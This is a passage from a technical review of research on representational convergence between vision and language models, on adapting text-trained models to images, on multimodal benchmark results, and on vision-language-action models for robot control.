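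Agreement between images and text did remain stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection's size. In a collection of a million items, this means comparing the nearest 10,000, which will mostly share a broad category with the query. The original test also compared about 1% of the items (10 out of 1,024). Koepke and colleagues conclude that the neighbourhoods that survived the shuffling test were already coarse. On this view, the "local" agreement that survived and the "global" agreement that disappeared are two measurements of the same overlap in broad categories.

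The link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models depends on scale in the same way. With a million items and k = 10, stronger language models no longer matched vision models better than weaker ones did, but the trend returned when k was 1% of the collection. The researchers also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 pictures. Agreement levelled off among models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although the trend partly continued when ability was measured in ways closer to text prediction. These comparisons used one family of vision models, so they do not rule out further gains in agreement when vision and language models improve together.

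Short captions could explain some of the mismatch, since they leave out most of what a picture contains. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between image and text models rose with caption length at first, then levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. On CKA, which mainly reflects broad structure, image–text agreement reached 83–92% of the level found between vision models, but on a stricter measure that compares the full ranking of distances, it reached only 51–58%. Language models agreed closely with one another about fine distinctions within a category, as did vision models, so each modality has a consistent fine structure of its own.

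This pattern fits the earlier argument about what a network can learn from text. Whether something is a car affects in many ways what people write about it, but the camera angle in a photo of it rarely does.

### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues separated these two differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* by introducing a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they built a *minimum spanning tree*, which connects all n items with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees.

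After calibration, all 204 pairs of models scored significantly above chance on this measure, and larger models generally scored higher. The researchers then made the local and global scores sensitive to distance by giving each shared link the weight

w = exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / t)

where d₁ and d₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two networks. A smaller t makes the test stricter. The table shows the weight of a link that is 10% longer in one network, and how much of the original scores remained.

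| Strictness t | Weight of a link 10% longer | Local score remaining | Global score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | under 0.01% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The stricter test was bound to lower the scores, but it also weakened the increase with model size, which is more important. You and colleagues conclude that the networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the items are.

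A month later, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) challenged the global half of this conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that the image and text trees shared. The supposedly global score therefore mostly measures the same thing as the neighbour score at k = 1.

Shi and colleagues also question whether the shuffling test rules out global convergence. The test's threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance similarity. If that chance level rises with model size faster than the actual score, calibration can remove or reverse a trend. The table shows the correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models.

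| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers chose the layers in advance instead of searching for the best pair, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. Global convergence therefore remains an open question. But these trends are weak support for the hypothesis, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results each rest on only three model sizes, and leaving out a step that limits extreme activations reversed the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layers, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score.

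Shi and colleagues argue that the collapse in larger collections comes at least partly from comparing the networks at a finer scale, which is compatible with the finding that the agreement is coarse. In their test, enlarging a collection from 256 to 16,384 pictures cut the typical image–text score from 0.091 to 0.0085. Scores for pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting values barely changed. Fine-scale agreement is therefore possible, but image and text networks mostly lack it.

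### What similarity leaves undecided

Even perfect agreement would not establish what the networks represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*. An internal state might be active whenever a dog is in view, but sometimes also when a horse is in view in poor light. Correlation alone cannot determine whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and is always right.

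Comparing two networks does not solve this problem, because both could have the same ambiguity. Their data could also share a bias. Photographers and writers both tend to show cows in fields, so both networks might associate cows with grass without representing what makes something a cow.

Landau and Keren favour theories that tie the content of a representation to its function, meaning what later parts of the system do with it and how it contributes to success. Either evolution or learning can give a state such a function. They recommend tracing how a network uses its internal states to perform particular tasks. The interventions on Othello-GPT's internal board come closer to this standard than any similarity score, because changing the represented board changed the predicted moves to match.

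The objection is stronger against the claim that networks are discovering the structure of reality than against the more modest claim that separately trained networks learn similar statistical structure. Landau and Keren accept that the more modest claim is compatible with the evidence.

### Matching without paired examples

If two networks arrange their representations of the same items similarly enough, it should be possible to match them without any examples of which representations correspond. In the same way, someone with two unlabelled maps of a country could match the cities by rotating one map until its pattern of cities fits the other.

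Translating between representations works very well for some text models. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one model's activations for a text into another model's. For one pair of models, the correct text was the closest match to the translation among 8,192 candidates 99% of the time.

Matching images to text is harder. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) uses only the similarities within each modality. It searches for the matching π that maximises the agreement between them, for example

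Σ Kᵢⱼ L_π(i)π(j)

where K contains the similarities between images and L those between words. Ten items already allow about 3.6 million matchings, so the method needs shortcuts. It found matches well above chance, but only for averages over whole categories of images, from datasets with at most 100 categories.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, October 2026) extended this to large collections of individual pictures and captions. The method sorts the pictures into 30 clusters and the captions into 30, then pairs the clusters whose similarity patterns fit best. It repeats this with different samples, then alternates between matching individual items and rotating one set of activations towards the other. None of the pictures used for fitting had its own caption in the text collection.

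Error is the share of incorrect captions that end up closer to a picture than the correct one. Random matching gives 0.5 and a perfect match gives 0. Across 21 combinations of vision and language models, the average error was 0.154. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million matched images and captions, had an error of 0.0006. The unpaired match sorted pictures into ten categories with 47.4% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. Taking the pictures and captions from different datasets raised the error to 0.236, which is still well below 0.5, so the method does not depend on a hidden one-to-one pairing.

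A month later, *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) greatly improved this result by pooling several networks. All the vision networks processed the same pictures, so the researchers knew which activations belonged together and could merge them into one representation. They did the same for the text networks, then matched the two merged representations without any paired examples. The table shows average results for 21 combinations of networks, each tested five times. A match counts as failed if its error is above 0.05.

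| Method | True pairs used | Error | Failed matches | Accuracy on ten image-labelling tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate match for each combination | 0 | 0.1457 | 68 of 105 | 10.9% |
| Pooled networks | 0 | 0.0099 | 0 of 105 | 19.6% |
| Direct fit to true pairs | 41,391 | 0.0036 | 0 of 105 | 24.7% |

The merged image and text representations had a CKA of 0.73, higher than that of any single pair of networks. The features that the vision networks share therefore seem closer to language than the features unique to each. This fits the finding that images on which the vision networks agree also match text better.

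Even the pooled match is far from exact. In a collection of 40,000 captions, an error of 0.0099 means that about 400 captions rank ahead of the correct one on average. These results are compatible with the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues found, because a search that gets the broad categories right can reach a low error without identifying the right caption.

Success also depends on the subject. For X-rays and other medical images with their descriptions, the pooled method had an error of 0.51, no better than chance, while a fit to true pairs had an error of 0.15. For molecules and their descriptions, the errors were 0.524 and 0.056. A much better match existed in both cases, but the method's criterion scored the wrong matches higher. Schnaus and colleagues had more success with some other scientific data, such as two kinds of measurement of the same cells, where the error was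 0.089. Across the scientific, medical and language data they tested, CKA explained 69% of the variation in how well matching worked. But computing CKA requires paired examples, so it cannot predict success where no pairs exist.

In all the image–text experiments, a network trained on images first turned each picture into activations. As Huh and colleagues point out, a shared arrangement would make it easier to connect such a network to a language model, but it would not let a model trained only on text process a photograph by itself.

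## Teaching a text-trained model to see

To give a language model a photograph, developers turn the photograph into lists of numbers like those for its tokens and place them before the text. A *vision encoder*, a network that turns an image into activations, does most of this work. It typically produces one list of numbers vⱼ for each patch of the picture. A much smaller network, the *adapter*, then converts these lists to the length that the language model requires. The simplest adapter is a linear map:

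iⱼ = W vⱼ

where W is a table of adjustable numbers. The language model then predicts a caption y₁, y₂, … as if the converted lists were earlier words:

P(caption | image) = Π P(yₜ | i₁, …, iₖ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the language model stays unchanged, it can describe the picture using only what it learned from text. The method therefore tests whether that knowledge applies to images.

### Captions from an unchanged language model

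Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, connected images to a 7-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. They called the system Frozen because the language model's parameters stayed fixed. They trained a vision encoder from scratch on about 3 million captioned pictures, adjusting it to reduce the language model's errors in predicting the captions. The encoder gave the language model only two lists of numbers per picture.

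The training data contained only captions, but Frozen could also answer some questions about pictures. It was right 29.5% of the time, or 38.2% with four worked examples in the prompt. A "blind" version, trained with blacked-out pictures, scored 26.2% and 33.3%, so the pictures added only three to five percentage points. A version that started without any training on text scored 0%. Frozen's ability to answer questions therefore came from its training on text, and the caption training only let it apply that ability to pictures.

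Frozen could sometimes connect a picture to a fact from text. Its training captions used general words such as "person" instead of names, so the model could not have learned from them who invented anything. When the researchers showed it an aeroplane and asked who invented this, it named the Wright brothers. The researchers had selected that example, however, and Frozen answered only 5.9% of questions correctly on a test that requires such outside knowledge. The blind version scored 3.3%, and a version with a much smaller language model scored 4.0%. The effect is small, but an integrated model should produce this kind of effect, because it would link the picture to a concept it already associates with facts from text.

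*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) trained only a linear map between an image encoder and a language model, leaving both networks unchanged. With CLIP as the encoder, the map had about 12.6 million parameters, 0.2% as many as the language model. A linear map can rotate and stretch the encoder's arrangement of images, but it adds no knowledge about which images belong together, so it works well only if that arrangement already roughly suits the language model.

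The researchers compared encoders that had learned from different amounts of language. The caption score is higher when a caption shares informative words with captions written by people. The last column of the table shows the language model's accuracy on questions about pictures after it was given four worked examples. The model scored 37.0% on these questions without the pictures.

| Encoder | Language in its training | Caption score | Named the right animal | Questions |
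|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFRN50, untrained | None | 5.0 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| BEIT | None | 18.9 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NFRN50 | Category labels | 28.5 | 43% | 39.2% |
| CLIP | Full captions | 43.9 | 59% | 40.3% |

BEIT had learned only by filling in hidden parts of images. When the language model used BEIT, it rarely named the right animal, but its wrong answers were as similar to the right animal as they were with the other encoders. BEIT apparently conveyed that a picture showed a small furry animal, but not that it was a squirrel. This matches the coarse agreement between separately trained image and text models. It was not enough for answering questions, and the language model did worse with BEIT's input than with no picture.

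The encoders also differed in design and in how many lists of numbers they supplied per picture, which makes their scores harder to compare. A further comparison removes most of this problem. When the researchers used a version of BEIT that had also learned to classify images, the caption score rose from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's. Category labels had taught BEIT to separate things that look alike but have different names.

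### Which kinds of text help

If a language model learns something from text that helps it with images, the text it was trained on should affect how well it later uses them. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning to See Before Seeing* by varying the text while keeping the later training on images the same. They trained 16 language models with 3 billion parameters from scratch, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as code, literature or law. They then connected each model to a vision encoder, trained an adapter on a million captioned images, and fine-tuned the system on 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of which included images.

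The evaluation used 16 sets of questions in four groups: general questions about everyday scenes, knowledge questions about science and mathematics, questions that require reading text or charts, and "vision-centric" questions, such as those about counting, depth and position. The models with the best vision-centric scores were trained on code, mathematics and academic writing, or on text about art and food. Models trained on ordinary web pages did best on general questions and on reading.

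To separate reasoning from visual description, Han and colleagues used another language model to label 1,024-token passages of text. They then varied the share of each kind from 0% to 100% of a 30-billion-token mixture. The average score rose with the share of reasoning text until that share reached about 75%. A little visual description was important, but the benefit of adding more soon levelled off. The best mixture they found had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

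This result is surprising if the language model mainly contributes knowledge of appearances, because only 3.7% of the code passages described anything visual, while 97.3% involved reasoning. The differences are modest, though, with average scores ranging from 30.7% to 32.7% across the mixtures in the search. Every run also used the same random seed, so small differences between neighbouring mixtures may not be meaningful.

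Han and colleagues also tested how well the 16 models could tell which object was present in a picture. Training on web pages again worked best, especially when the object was small, perhaps because web pages mention such a wide variety of things. No narrower source improved perception consistently. Removing the perception examples from fine-tuning caused the largest drops on general questions and reading. Removing the reasoning examples had a smaller effect, which suggests the language model already had much of the ability to reason.

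The researchers also compared three encoders. With all three, more reasoning text improved performance on tasks that required reasoning, but the trends in perception differed by encoder. The division between the two abilities is only rough, however. Across 105 models, scores on general questions and reading had a correlation of 0.37, and scores on knowledge and vision-centric questions had a correlation of 0.33.

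The benefits of scale also varied by type of question. In models from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, scores on general and knowledge questions rose with both model size and the amount of text. Reading scores depended much more on model size than on the amount of text. On vision-centric questions, the largest models gained most from extra text, while the smaller models' scores levelled off early.

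Han and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One used a mixture chosen for language tasks, and the other had more code, mathematics and academic writing. The second scored 38.6% on the image tests, compared with 37.3% for the first. It also overtook the first at predicting text after about 600 billion tokens, so its gain on images may come partly from being a better language model in general.

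### Learning from text and images together

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, describes a different approach, in which one network learns from text and images from the beginning. The researchers kept the image data at 50 billion tokens and added between 0 and 200 billion tokens of text, which raised the share of text from 0% to as much as 80%. After the same fine-tuning on questions about images, scores rose steadily with the amount of text in all four groups of questions, with the largest relative gains on knowledge questions and reading.

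Training on text also improved image generation. The pictures matched their descriptions better, and prediction error fell even when the network generated pictures without a description, so a better understanding of prompts cannot be the only cause.

Another experiment suggests a simpler explanation for this than a shared model of the world. The researchers replaced the ordinary text with strings in which each "word" was a single letter repeated several times. These strings contain no information about the world, yet they reduced the error in generating images more than ordinary text did. In a version that worked directly on pixels, the reduction was 2.2% with descriptions and 2.8% without them. Learning an easy second task seems to help the network for reasons unrelated to the task's content. The experiment measured only image generation, so the content of text may still matter for answering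 questions.

Images helped language much less. Adding captioned images to a fixed 50 billion tokens of text made the network slightly worse at language tasks and at predicting text. The researchers attribute this largely to the difference between captions and ordinary writing. Training on image generation had almost no effect on language. Pictures of plain coloured backgrounds improved text prediction, whereas real photographs made it worse, so here too the benefit did not come from information about the world.

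These results depended on which parts of the network text and images shared. In the tests with letter strings and plain backgrounds, sharing every layer made performance worse on both. Text and images helped each other when they shared attention but each had its own version of the processing step that follows it. The researchers conclude that the two modalities compete for the network's capacity when they share that step.

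Training a network on text alone and adding images later, as adapters do, made it slightly worse at answering questions about images in one set of experiments. The researchers trained networks on up to 800 billion tokens of text before any images, then for an identical period on both. The longer the text-only period, the less active the image-processing parts were and the less attention the network directed to the picture, an effect they call "vision laziness". In their largest comparison, which used the same amount of image data in both cases, a network that had images from the start averaged 41.4% on questions about images, compared with 40.7% for one that received them later.

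### Other explanations for the transfer

The success of adapters is weaker evidence for a shared world model when the vision encoder was trained with captions. CLIP, for example, was trained to give each picture a representation similar to that of its caption, so language had partly shaped its activations before anyone connected it to a language model.

Gu, Clark and Kembhavi (2022), in *I can't believe there's no images!*, trained a system to judge whether a written description supports or contradicts a sentence, using CLIP's activations for the description. When they gave it CLIP's activations for a photograph instead, it was right 75.9% of the time, compared with 77.7% when trained on photographs. The skill carried over because CLIP had already connected images and text. The researchers still had to add random noise to the text activations during training, because CLIP's activations for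 photographs and captions occupied separate regions.

But captions cannot explain all the results. Two of the encoders that Han and colleagues used, DINOv2 and MAE, had learned from images alone, and reasoning text still improved the scores. In the Meta and Oxford experiments, text also helped the version without a pretrained encoder. Both projects still needed captioned images to connect pictures to words, so neither shows that a text-trained model can interpret pictures without such examples.

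**Questions that need no picture.** A better language model can also score higher by guessing better. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) gave four leading models the questions from six widely used tests without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average and often described images that did not exist. Some of this is luck, since a model that is normally right 80% of the time would keep 31% of its accuracy by guessing at random among four options.

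A text-only model with 3 billion parameters was fine-tuned on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outperformed all the leading models and, on average, beat radiologists by more than 10%. Its success came from more than luck, since the wording of the questions and patterns in the collection had given away many of the answers.

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) checked 23,250 questions from 18 tests. Five models given only the text correctly answered 66.7% of the questions on AI2D, a test about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of university subjects. Yuan and colleagues discarded 40.7% of all 23,250 questions because models could answer them too often without the image.

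AI2D and MMMU are both classed as knowledge questions in the experiments by Han and colleagues and in the later study at Meta and Oxford. Some of the improvement on knowledge questions may therefore reflect better guesses from the question text alone. Han and colleagues found direct evidence that such guessing raises scores. When they first fine-tuned their better 7-billion-parameter model on the questions without the images, its later score with images rose from 29.0% to 31.3% on knowledge but fell from 23.6% to 22.6% on reading.

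Studies differ on how often models can answer visual questions without the image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), 46% of 4,751 questions were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models. Chance could account for many of these answers, since five independent guesses among four options would include a correct one 76% of the time. It is also possible to write questions that require the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered the scores of six open models on the basic questions by 34 to 61 percentage points.

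**General reasoning.** Text may also teach a model to follow steps and apply rules, whatever the subject. In one question, Han and colleagues defined a bounding box as a rectangle whose edges touch an object's outermost pixels, then asked which of two boxes fitted a fork better. A model could apply this definition well without having learned from text what forks look like.

Han and colleagues asked their models to explain such answers and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code reasoning in the training text rose from 0% to 100%, the proportion of logically sound explanations rose from 4.5% to 9.5%, and the explanations became about six times as long. The improvement is consistent with a transfer of reasoning skill, but more than 90% of the explanations were still unsound, and their greater length may partly reflect the style of the training text.

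**Concepts that do not carry over.** The Meta and Oxford researchers tested more directly whether one representation serves different tasks. They used computer-generated scenes of simple objects so they could remove a single concept from one part of the training. For example, they could train a network to describe yellow objects and answer questions about them, but never to draw anything yellow.

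When asked to draw a yellow object, this network did no better than one that had never encountered yellow in either task. Networks trained with a colour or shape in the drawing task but not in the descriptions and questions failed in the same way. This resembles the reversal curse, in which a language model can recall a fact in only one direction. Position, size and number partly carried over from understanding to drawing. The failures are evidence against the networks having a single representation of each concept that every task can use.

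However, the two tasks were not completely separate. When the researchers later fine-tuned the networks on the missing colours and shapes, those that had already practised drawing them learned to answer questions about them faster, with an average accuracy 13 to 27 percentage points higher over the course of fine-tuning. The networks had learned something useful from drawing, but they needed further examples before they could use it to answer questions.

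### What current models still get wrong

Leading models have improved quickly at some spatial tasks. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) reports results from the research organisation Epoch AI, which tested whether models could find mistakes in assembled furniture from a photograph. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 28% for the best model in November 2025. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw the floor plan of a flat from about 20 photographs of its interior. On a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect ones score 1, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as people.

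Other tests still show large gaps. *SpatialSkill* (2026) reports results on City-Cube, which requires models to combine several views of a scene. In another test, from Princeton University, models see four photographs of interiors and must identify the one from a different place. A Chinese news report, *普林斯顿大学推出 SSoN 空间智能基准* (Yang, 2026), gives the results.

| Task | Best model tested | People |
|---|---|---|
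| City-Cube, all questions | 58.1% | 88.3% |
| City-Cube, taking another viewpoint | 51.9% | 87.4% |
| City-Cube, world knowledge | 73.4% | 78.6% |
| Photograph from a different place | 39.7% | 83.3% |

The difference between the two kinds of ability is especially clear in the City-Cube results. The models came close to people on world knowledge, which text describes well, but fell far behind at working out how a scene looks from another position. The best model tested overall was Qwen3.5-27B, which is much smaller than the leading models, so the gap may be narrower for those. On the Princeton test, most models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing.

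A larger language model does not necessarily fix such problems. On *Sophon* (2026), which tests simple spatial relations, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen-VL scored 54.7% and a 7-billion-parameter version scored 51.1%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, scored just over 80%. Predicting how a scene will change is also hard. The best of 21 models scored 58.0% on *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026).

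The newest models still make mistakes that few people would make. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of law journals on a library shelf. Asked whether two more white books would fit, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said in all three attempts that there was too little space, despite visible gaps. In another photograph, they described the taut chains of a horse-drawn plough as slack. Elorian chose these examples to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

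*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a broader test of elementary tasks, such as counting blocks and reading signs. Each problem appears in four variants to check whether models answer consistently. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Some prompts contain only text, so the remaining errors are not all visual.

On the Princeton test, written hints improved accuracy only slightly. Giving the models the camera's true position and settings helped more, but they still got fewer than half of the questions right. Fine-tuning on similar questions nearly doubled accuracy, even for rooms that were not in the training data. The models could therefore learn to compare views of a room, but their earlier training on text and images had not taught them to do it reliably.

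## From text and images to robot movement

A *vision-language-action model* is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a language model trained to process images, and fine-tune it on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. If the network has learned a usable model of the world from text and images, it should succeed with objects, rooms and requests that are not in these recordings.

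### From an instruction to a movement

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) showed that a vision-language model could output robot movements in the same way as text. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) compares the importance of RT-2, a Google DeepMind model, for robotics to that of GPT-3 for language models.

RT-2 codes each movement as eight whole numbers. One tells the robot whether to stop, three change the position of its hand, three change the hand's orientation and one sets the gripper. For every number except the first, the researchers divided the possible range into 256 equal bins. If a quantity runs from −m to m, the middle of bin b is

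x = −m + 2m(b + ½) / 256

Given the instruction "I'm hungry", a version of RT-2 that had learned to write a plan before acting produced "pick rxbar chocolate", followed by the numbers 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255. If the hand can move up to 5 cm in each direction per step, then 128, 124 and 136 mean moves of 0.2 mm, −1.4 mm and 3.3 mm along the three axes. The next three numbers turn the hand, and 255 puts the gripper at one end of its range. The robot makes this movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the model produces another eight numbers. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, does this one to three times a second.

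The numbers are ordinary tokens, so the network is trained with the same objective as for text and therefore learns to predict what a human operator would do next. The objective does not require it to predict the movement's effects.

Many later systems leave the movements to a separate action module. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe how this works in π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. The vision-language part first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the spice bottle". A smaller network then produces a whole series of movements, each consisting of 16 numbers for two arms, two grippers and a wheeled base. It uses *flow matching*, which starts from random numbers a and improves them in small steps:

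a ← a + δ · v(a, image, subtask)

Here v is the direction in which the network has learned to shift the numbers, and δ is the step size. After several steps, the random numbers become a plausible movement, without any rounding to bins.

### What RT-2 gained from text and images

RT-2's robot data came from 13 robots that operators steered around an office kitchen over 17 months. The recordings covered only seven skills, such as picking up an object or opening a drawer. Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials. On familiar tasks, two versions of RT-2 succeeded 91% and 93% of the time, about the same as RT-1 (92%), a much smaller predecessor without vision-language pretraining. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, both versions succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1.

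RT-2 was also far larger than RT-1, so the researchers compared networks of the same size with different training.

| Training | 5 billion parameters | 55 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data only, from scratch | 9% | not tested |
| Pretraining, then robot data | 42% | 52% |
| Pretraining, then robot data mixed with web data | 44% | 63% |

The difference between 9% and 44% probably overstates what pretraining contributed, because a network with 5 billion parameters is very large for the amount of robot data. The pretrained network scored only 12 percentage points higher than RT-1, which reached 32% on the same tests with 35 million parameters.

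Another test used instructions whose meaning the robot data could not have taught, such as moving an apple to the cup of the same colour, pushing a can onto a picture of a heart or bringing the can to the person with glasses. Some instructions were in Spanish, German or French. The researchers ran each instruction five times. The best version of RT-2 succeeded 60% of the time, and RT-1 succeeded 17% of the time. This is good evidence of cross-modal transfer, because to succeed the network had to connect a word to something in the camera image and use that connection to direct a movement it had practised on other objects.

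The pretraining did not supply new movements. RT-2 performed poorly at wiping with a towel, folding a towel or grasping an object by its handle. In a separate set-up, a related model that had learned to push blocks across a table could identify unfamiliar objects but not predict how they would respond to a push. Given an instruction about a pen, it moved to the pen but let it roll off the table. It also failed with a banana, because the robot pushed too far from the fruit's centre of mass.

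### Which abilities carry over to control

If robots benefit from a general model of the world, better vision-language models should make better robot controllers. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by attaching the same small action module to nine vision-language models, training them on the same robot data, and evaluating them in three simulators.

Models without pretraining did very badly in two of the simulators, so pretraining clearly helped. But a model's skill at answering questions about pictures predicted its success at control in only one simulator. In another, the smallest model succeeded in 60.4% of its 96 trials, while the largest, with about 18 times as many parameters, succeeded in 44.8%. Extra training on robot-related questions, such as where to point or how far away an object is, improved the models' answers but not their control.

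The vision encoder seems to be part of the problem. When Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed during robot training, success in the simulator with 96 trials fell from 48% to 24% for one model and from 55% to 13% for another. Keeping the table of word vectors fixed made little difference, but the rest of the language model could still adapt, so this comparison does not show that language matters less.

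One explanation is that the encoders had learned from real photographs and could not interpret simulated ones. To test this, the researchers first trained a model to predict movements from real pictures, then kept its vision encoder fixed during the final robot training. Success rose from 27.6% to 45.7% when the encoder was trained in the first stage, but only to 28.0% when it was kept fixed in both. The original encoder apparently left out visual details that a robot needs even with real pictures. Captions and questions rarely depend on details such as exactly where a gripper would touch a spoon.

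Tests on physical robots also show large gains from pretraining. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), a pretrained model succeeded 76.9% of the time when the researchers changed the objects, positions, backgrounds or instructions, compared with 36.2% for the same design without pretraining. The pretraining covered robot actions as well as text and images, so the difference does not measure the effect of text and images alone.

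### Learning from human hands and other robots

Videos of people contain information about movement that captions leave out. Kareer and colleagues recorded 14 hours of people doing household tasks while wearing cameras on their heads and wrists. They tracked 17 points on each hand, calculated the hand's position and orientation, and treated the hand as another kind of robot gripper. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on a mixture of these videos and recordings of robots doing similar tasks. Each test included something that appeared only in the human videos.

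| Task | Seen only in human videos | Robot data only | With human videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs by colour | The sorting | 57% | 78% |

The scores are success rates for the first two tasks and the share of objects the robot placed correctly for the others. The kitchen and home were new to the robot, but the model's training data included videos recorded there.

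The vision-language model underneath π0.5 had presumably encountered sorting and colours many times in text and pictures. Without the human videos, however, the robot in the egg task placed the eggs at random. The knowledge was probably somewhere in the network, but the part that chose movements did not use it.

The benefit also depended on earlier robot training. When Kareer and colleagues started from a vision-language model with no robot training, or with only a quarter of the usual variety in that training, human videos did not help. With 75% or more of the variety, the videos helped considerably, and recordings from other types of robot increased the gain further. As the variety grew, the network's activations for human and robot recordings also began to overlap. The researchers suggest that the network learns to represent actions independently of the body performing them. They did not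 test whether changing these activations changed the movements, so the evidence for this explanation is correlational.

The model learned both goals and movements from human videos. When only the subtask generator learned from the videos, the action module misapplied the generator's instructions, for example by reaching for spice bottles that were already on the tray. When only the action module learned from them, the subtask generator kept producing the instruction to pick up a bottle the robot was already holding. But the researchers could not reliably estimate how far a human hand was open, so the model learned when to close its gripper from robot data alone.

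Robots can similarly learn from data collected on other robots. For the table-clearing task, 400 demonstrations on a different type of arm improved performance, though less than demonstrations on the target robot. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the company's later π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms after training on folding only with much smaller ones. It had trained on other tasks with the industrial arms.

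The newest systems are no longer restricted, as RT-2 was, to movements they have practised. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) describes a robot from the company Generalist that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with the banana. When given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. The model, GEN-1.5, can also attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without any change to its parameters. These are selected demonstrations, but they suggest real flexibility. Generalist attributes this flexibility to a very large collection of human manipulation data, so it is not evidence that models learn movement from text.

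The experiments suggest that text and images help a robot identify objects, interpret requests and choose a target, but that it has to learn about contact and the motion of objects mostly from recordings of movement. The evidence on force and timing is indirect, because these tests mainly measure whether the robot completed the task.

### When robot training damages earlier abilities

Fine-tuning on robot recordings can also destroy abilities that made a vision-language model attractive. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) used questions about science diagrams, text in photographs and university subjects to compare models before and after robot training. OpenVLA started from Prismatic, and the researchers' own model, VLM2VLA, from Google's Gemma 3.

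| Model | Diagrams | Text in photographs | University subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic | 54.6% | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 78.5% | 68.9% | 46.0% |
| VLM2VLA | 74.0% | 64.9% | 42.7% |

OpenVLA scored 0% on the multiple-choice diagram questions, which is worse than guessing. It had therefore stopped giving usable answers, so its score cannot measure how much of the underlying knowledge survived.

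VLM2VLA avoids most of the damage in two ways. It writes movements as ordinary text, such as an instruction to move forward 4.2 centimetres, which is closer to the language model's original training data. It also keeps the original parameters fixed and trains only small additions to them, a method called *low-rank adaptation*.

They then ran more than 800 trials on a robot arm. OpenVLA, which was trained on much more varied robot data, did best at simple, familiar tasks. VLM2VLA did better when the instruction was in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi, or when the robot had to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a character from *Pokémon*. It succeeded in 60% of 30 trials on the *Pokémon* task, compared with 30% for a version that coded movements with rarely used tokens, even though that version could still answer questions about pictures. The network therefore has to connect its knowledge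 to movement as well as preserve it.

The method greatly limits the robot's speed and dexterity. VLM2VLA typically took 6.1 seconds to generate each group of movements, could not rotate the gripper, and relied on a separate model to check whether it had finished each step.

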